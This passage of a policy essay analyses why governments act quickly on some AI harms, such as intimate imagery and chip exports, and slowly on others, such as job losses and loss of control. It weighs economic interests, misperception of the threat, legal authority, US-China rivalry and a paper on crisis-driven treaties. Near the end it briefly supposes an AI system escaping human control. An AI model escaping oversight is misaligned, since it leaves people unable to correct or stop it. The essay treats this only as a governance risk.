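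| Loss of control | **Partly fits.** Costly bills stall and cheap ones pass, but the EU kept its enforcement date. | **Partly fits.** Many legislators knew little before 2026, but the July attack brought only voluntary federal measures. |

The interest account scores better, but it has an unfair advantage. Almost every policy helps some powerful group and hurts another, so someone who chooses the group after seeing the government's response can make the account fit any row. With chips, for example, they could say that the armed forces' interests outweighed Nvidia's. To avoid this, the scores count only the interests of the companies or owners who would pay for the remedy.

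Misperception is easier to refute, since new information should change policy. Its best case is Mythos.

### Visible harms are often cheap to prevent

Visible harms often have cheap remedies, which makes it hard to tell whether economic interests or misperception of the threat explains how governments respond. Banning a nudify app removes nothing from the economy that most people value. Preventing loss of control over AI, which almost nobody has experienced, might mean halting training at several of the world's richest companies. A government would deal with the apps first whether it was responding to visible harms or avoiding expensive remedies.

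The informative cases are those where visibility and cost pull in opposite directions:

| | Remedy costs powerful companies little | Remedy costs powerful companies a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible harm** | Intimate imagery: binding laws | Job losses: no major federal law |
| **Less visible harm** | Incident reporting for frontier AI: laws in some states, none from Congress | Limits on training: none. Chip exports: binding controls |

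Congress has not acted on job losses, though they are visible, or passed an incident reporting law, though it would cost little. On this evidence, a measure seems to need both a visible harm and a low cost, and chip controls are the exception. But each combination of visibility and cost has only one or two cases, and AI's part in job losses is less visible than the losses themselves.

Congress may soon provide a better test of whether misperception of the threat slows governments' responses. Incident reporting costs companies about as much after the Hugging Face attack as it did before, but the danger is now easier to see. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. If Congress makes such reports compulsory in 2027, the danger's greater visibility will probably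 be part of the reason. The change of majority will make its effect harder to isolate, because Democrats already favored such rules more than Republicans did.

### Legal authority, staff and rivalry

The fastest responses came from officials who already had the power to act. The Federal Reserve could call the banks to a meeting, and the Commerce Department could change export rules without a vote in Congress. Some of the differences in speed may therefore have little to do with beliefs about AI or the cost to companies.

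A new federal law faces more obstacles. It needs some Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and Democrats will be about 11 senators and 31 House members short of that if everyone votes. According to National Law Review, many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections, and those on children's online safety and chip controls have the best chances.

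Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto is useful because it could push Congress towards light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Such obstacles to legislation prevent serious mistakes if the danger is modest, but if it is large and growing, they block the remedy until after it has become urgent.

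Legal authority does not fully explain how the government responds, since it found a way to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable in June. That intervention concerned cybersecurity, where the administration has generally been most ready to act.

Governments also lack staff and money. Wilkinson and colleagues compare the €1 billion that the EU set aside to implement and enforce its AI Act with an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026 alone. A regulator can spend less than the companies it oversees and still do its job, but only if it has people who can test their models. Officials sometimes make the shortage worse. WilmerHale says lawmakers will ask how recent staffing and budget cuts have weakened the main US civilian cybersecurity agency. Those cuts are hard to reconcile with the urgency officials showed over Mythos, and neither economic interests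 nor misperception of the threat explains them well.

Rivalry with China may be the most important of these other causes, because it explains both fast action on chips and slow action on loss of control. Keeping chips from China protects the American lead in AI, but the United States might lose that lead if it limited its own training. Kraus attributes democracies' turn from safety towards growth in 2025 to this rivalry, the Trump administration's influence, pressure from industry and AI's commercial success. That year's statement on AI by the G7, a group of large democratic economies, did not include the word "safety".

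The rivalry between the United States and China rests partly on interests and partly on beliefs. A president who refuses to pause AI development despite knowing that China would match the pause is protecting an advantage, while one who refuses because they believe China would never agree may be misjudging it. The new dialogue between the two governments could help correct that belief if it is wrong.

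### Would only a crisis bring countries together?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress towards global rules may become possible only when the costs of inaction are too great to ignore. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. The United States has no incentive to restrain its AI companies through a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models. Smaller countries want access to the technology more than they want rules.
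2. Better summits or clearer principles would not change any of this.
3. A crisis could, because it forces quick decisions, weakens those who would normally block action and makes cooperation look necessary.

They attribute the deadlock to the political economy of AI rather than to a lack of foresight, which places them close to the interest account. But they also describe failures of perception, writing that the costs of failing to govern AI are poorly understood and that the diplomats who would negotiate an agreement are largely unaware of what AI implies. Their own evidence suggests that economic interests and misperception both contribute to the deadlock.

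Three past crises led to different amounts of international reform. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, in which hackers locked victims' files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution was in charge. Covid-19 killed millions of people but led to few lasting international arrangements.

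From these cases they conclude that a crisis is most likely to bring lasting rules if four conditions hold:

- Nobody can deny what the problem is.
- It hurts all the major powers about equally.
- It affects a field where people already trust technical experts, such as finance or cybersecurity.
- Institutions for coordinating a response already exist.

The study does not compare its three crises with similar problems that governments solved in calmer times, so it cannot show that a crisis is necessary. One of its own examples suggests otherwise. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. They could use a draft that the United States had prepared years earlier, and they had been waiting for political agreement, not a disaster. The Mythos response also suggests that a credible warning can be enough, although it involved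 national precautions rather than a treaty.

Events since the paper appeared in March 2026 allow a rough test of its theory. The attack on Hugging Face was easy to understand and concerned cybersecurity, so it met two of the conditions fairly well. But it did not hurt China and the United States equally, and no international body was responsible for responding. The theory therefore predicts some domestic action and little international coordination, which is roughly what happened. The domestic response was a voluntary accord, and the two governments agreed on a channel for talks. They did so after an incident far smaller than the crises in the paper, so modest coordination seems to need less of a shock than binding rules do.

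Loss of control fits the four conditions especially poorly. A catastrophe would probably begin with one company's model, and other countries could blame that company or its government, as countries blamed one another over Covid-19. An AI failure that froze banks everywhere would fit the conditions much better. Governments might then regulate how banks use AI without restricting the training of more capable models.

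Governments may also respond to a crisis too slowly. Within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, countries adopted a convention on warning one another about nuclear accidents. But the main American banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act, became law 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. A capability that doubles every four months would grow about 45-fold in that time. The argument that a crisis would prompt regulation also assumes that people survive the first one with enough control to regulate what comes next, which is in doubt if an AI system has escaped.

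Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare now, before any disaster, by drafting treaties, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, setting up emergency channels and deciding who may order a model to shut down. Negotiators could leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement, for later. This preparation would shorten the last two steps of a response, choosing a measure and carrying it out. It would cost companies almost nothing until someone used the plans, so cost would be a poor excuse for governments to neglect it.
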